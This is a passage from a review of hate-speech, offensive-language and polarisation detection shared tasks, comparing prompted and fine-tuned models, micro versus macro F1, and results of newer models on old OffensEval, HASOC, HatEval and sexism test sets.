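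### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Kadasi, Tiwari and Singh (2026) entered the prompted Gemma model, described in *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9*. They did not train it on the task, but wrote 12 English prompts, ranging from a bare request to answer 0 or 1 to a full definition with worked examples. They used the labelled training data to choose one prompt for all the languages. Macko, Debnath and Simko (2026), in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the training texts of all 22 languages together. They added altered copies of some texts, for example in capitals or with letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets.

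The fine-tuned model's average is three points higher, but nearly all of that gap comes from Hausa and Italian. According to Kadasi and colleagues' figures, the prompted model flagged none of the Hausa texts as polarised and only about three of the 1,538 Italian texts, although nearly half of the Italian texts were polarised. Both systems average 0.80 over the other 20 languages, with the prompted model scoring higher in nine and the fine-tuned model in 11.

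The failures in Hausa and Italian look more like a fault in the prompt or the processing than an inability to handle the languages. When the same team prompted Gemma to identify the type of polarisation, it recognised religious hostility in Italian quite well, with an F1 of 0.75. Kadasi and colleagues blame their cautious prompt, which led the model to flag only explicit hostility.

For the type of polarisation, prompting did better. Kadasi and colleagues averaged 0.587, while Macko and colleagues, who switched to a fine-tuned Gemma model of the same size, averaged 0.529. But the best entries averaged about 0.64, and two teams' results cannot settle which approach is better in general. The small LaBSE baseline is a useful reminder here. It beat the prompted model on average for detecting polarisation and equalled the best entry in Persian. (The two teams' papers print different baseline scores,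 which average 0.76, about level with the prompted model.)

### Bangla hate speech in 2025

A 2025 task on Bangla shows how the choice of measure can hide a weakness. In *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1*, Saha, Asib and Hoque (2025) describe their entries to the task, which had 35,522 training texts and 10,200 test texts. Systems had to identify the type of hate, its target, or both along with its severity.

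The team averaged the probabilities from three transformers, one pretrained on Bangla and two on a range of Indian languages. It scored 72.75 per cent on classifying the type of hate and came ninth. Of the organisers' baselines, always answering "none" scored 56.4 per cent and a classifier based on short word sequences scored 60.2. In the team's own experiments, a recurrent network scored 69.4 per cent, the best single transformer 74.0 and the three transformers together 75.7. Switching from a recurrent network to a transformer therefore added about five points, and combining the three transformers added less than two.

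These scores are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each text has one label. In the test set, 29 texts were labelled as sexist and 179 as religious hate, so a system that missed all of them would lose only two percentage points. Saha and colleagues report that their system found very few texts in either class, a failure that macro F1 would have made obvious.

For the joint task, each transformer was trained to predict type, severity and target together. Joint training corrected some errors and caused others. For example, it helped the system identify a political party as the target of one post, but led it to misclassify profanity as abuse in another.

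### New models on old test sets

The simplest way to remove the effect of changing data is to run new systems on an old test set. In their retrospective, Zampieri and colleagues gave six open language models a summary of OLID's definition and asked, "In one word, is the following comment offensive or not?" Flan-T5 did best, scoring 0.793 on the 2019 tweets and 0.910 on the 2020 tweets, compared with 0.829 and 0.920 for the competition winners. Llama 2 scored 0.874 on the 2020 tweets, while RedPajama scored 0.267 on the 2019 tweets, worse than random guessing.

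Flan-T5 scored nearly 12 points higher on the 2020 test set than on the 2019 one, with the same prompt and no new training, which is further evidence that the 2020 tweets were easier. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,000 tasks, some of which may have used similar labels. Zampieri and colleagues could not rule out that the models' training data included the test tweets.

These models are now outdated. In 2026, Edman and colleagues reported results for GPT-5 mini and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they fine-tuned on 36 datasets, including the training data from these competitions.

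| Test | Best published by others | Qwen3 (32B), fine-tuned | GPT-5 mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2020, offensive or not | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.897 |
| OffensEval 2020, targeted or not | 0.746 | 0.652 | 0.671 |
| OffensEval 2020, kind of target | 0.715 | 0.754 | 0.607 |
| HASOC 2019, harmful or not | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.727 |
| HASOC 2019, kind of harm | 0.545 | 0.580 | 0.548 |
| HatEval, hateful or not | 0.708 | 0.598 | 0.668 |
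| Sexism 2023, sexist or not | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.730 |
| Sexism 2023, four categories | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.419 |
| Sexism 2023, 11 types | 0.561 | 0.579 | 0.410 |

The sexism rows in Edman and colleagues' table need caution. The table lists 2,000 test comments, which is the size of the development set, while the official test set had 4,000. The best published score in the table is also higher than the 0.875 that won the competition.

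Progress on a fixed test set looks slow. The best HASOC score for English was 0.79 in 2019, and the best that Edman and colleagues found seven years later was 0.795. The best HatEval score rose more, from 0.65 to 0.71. GPT-5 mini beat the 2019 HatEval winner by about two points without training on the task, which is impressive given how misleading the training tweets were for the original teams.

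The prompts probably lowered GPT-5 mini's scores. For the binary tasks, Edman and colleagues asked only a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text "should be classified as" hateful. They gave category names without definitions. A person asked to sort sexist comments into "derogation" and "animosity" without definitions would also do badly. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, so these scores are weak evidence of what a stronger one could do with the full guidelines.

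Old test sets can also hide progress. When the labels contain errors, a better system may lose points for correct answers. Fine-tuned systems have an advantage because they can learn the patterns in a dataset's labels, including the mistakes. Contamination can't explain low scores, because memorised labels would raise them.

### From higher scores to better detection

The argument that detection has improved because scores have risen depends on four premises:

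1. The labels mean the same thing in both tests.
2. The texts are equally hard to classify.
3. The systems have not learned the answers from the test data.
4. The test resembles the conditions in which people will use the system.

| Evidence | Same labels | Same difficulty | No leakage | Relevant to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval's higher English score in 2020 | Nearly | No | Probably | Not shown |
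| HASOC's higher English score in 2021 | On paper | Unknown | Doubtful, because teams saw test scores | Not shown |
| BERT against older methods in OffensEval 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| New models on old test sets | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Not shown |
| POLAR's scores against those of earlier tasks | No | Unknown | Probably | Not shown |

BERT's success in 2019 is the best evidence in the table, because the first three premises all hold. It supports the narrower conclusion that BERT classified OLID's tweets better than other methods did. BERT also did well on unfamiliar datasets, so its advantage was probably more general.

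The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. HateDay's random sample of tweets comes much closer to real use, but it covers only one day. It shows how well systems worked in 2024, but there is no comparable earlier sample to show whether they had improved.

### Methods, languages, data and moderation

The winning systems are good evidence of progress in methods up to the arrival of pretrained transformers, but much weaker evidence afterwards. Since 2020 the leading teams have tended to use similar models, and their scores have often been too close to tell apart. Fine-tuned language models won many of POLAR's rankings, but SMASH's smaller models also succeeded, so size was not decisive.

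Language coverage has improved. In 2023 Zampieri and colleagues found that only one of their six models could handle Arabic, Greek and Turkish, and none supported Danish. Three years later, one open model with English prompts scored at least 0.66 in 20 of POLAR's 22 languages. Coverage is still uneven within a task. On average, POLAR's systems recognised 24 per cent of the polarisation about gender or sexuality in Amharic and 83 per cent in Chinese.

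The data have also improved. For the sexism task, Kirk and colleagues trained 19 women as annotators, had three of them label each comment, and published their individual labels. They also used six different methods to find comments, which may be why the best systems' errors were mostly missed sexism, whereas those in HatEval were mostly false alarms. Researchers still use such datasets long after the competition. *Explaining Matters* (2025) compares newer methods with the 2023 entries, and Edman and colleagues found that training on all 36 datasets together beat training on each one separately in 14 of 17 tests.

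The shared tasks provide very little evidence of progress toward usable moderation. Their samples are unlike a platform's posts, and the tasks don't test whether users could successfully challenge a system's mistakes. Systems may well have become more useful to moderators, but a rise in macro F1 cannot show that they have.

### Are shared tasks still needed?

Some of these results suggest that general models could replace the traditional shared task. Kadasi and colleagues came first in Polish without training a model, so a platform could perhaps write its rules into a prompt and change them the same day. It would not need to pay people to read thousands of abusive posts, work that Kirk and colleagues describe as expensive and potentially harmful to annotators.

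Defenders of shared tasks can reply that Kadasi and colleagues still needed labelled texts to choose their prompt, and that trained systems won in more languages: UTokyo and NYCU-NLP, which both fine-tuned their models, came first in 11 between them. A general model's standard for "hateful" may also differ from a platform's rules, and the platform can only find out by comparing the model's answers with those of people who know the rules.

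The reply is more convincing for test data than for training data. As models get better at following instructions, large training sets will probably matter less, especially in widely spoken languages. Organisers could then spend more of their budget on careful test labels. They could also give every system the same written rules, change one rule, and check whether each system's answers change accordingly. No earlier edition of OffensEval or HASOC tested this, although platforms revise their rules often.

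Even a small test set can prevent a serious failure. A hundred labelled Italian texts from POLAR would include about 47 polarised ones, and the prompted Gemma model would probably flag none of them.
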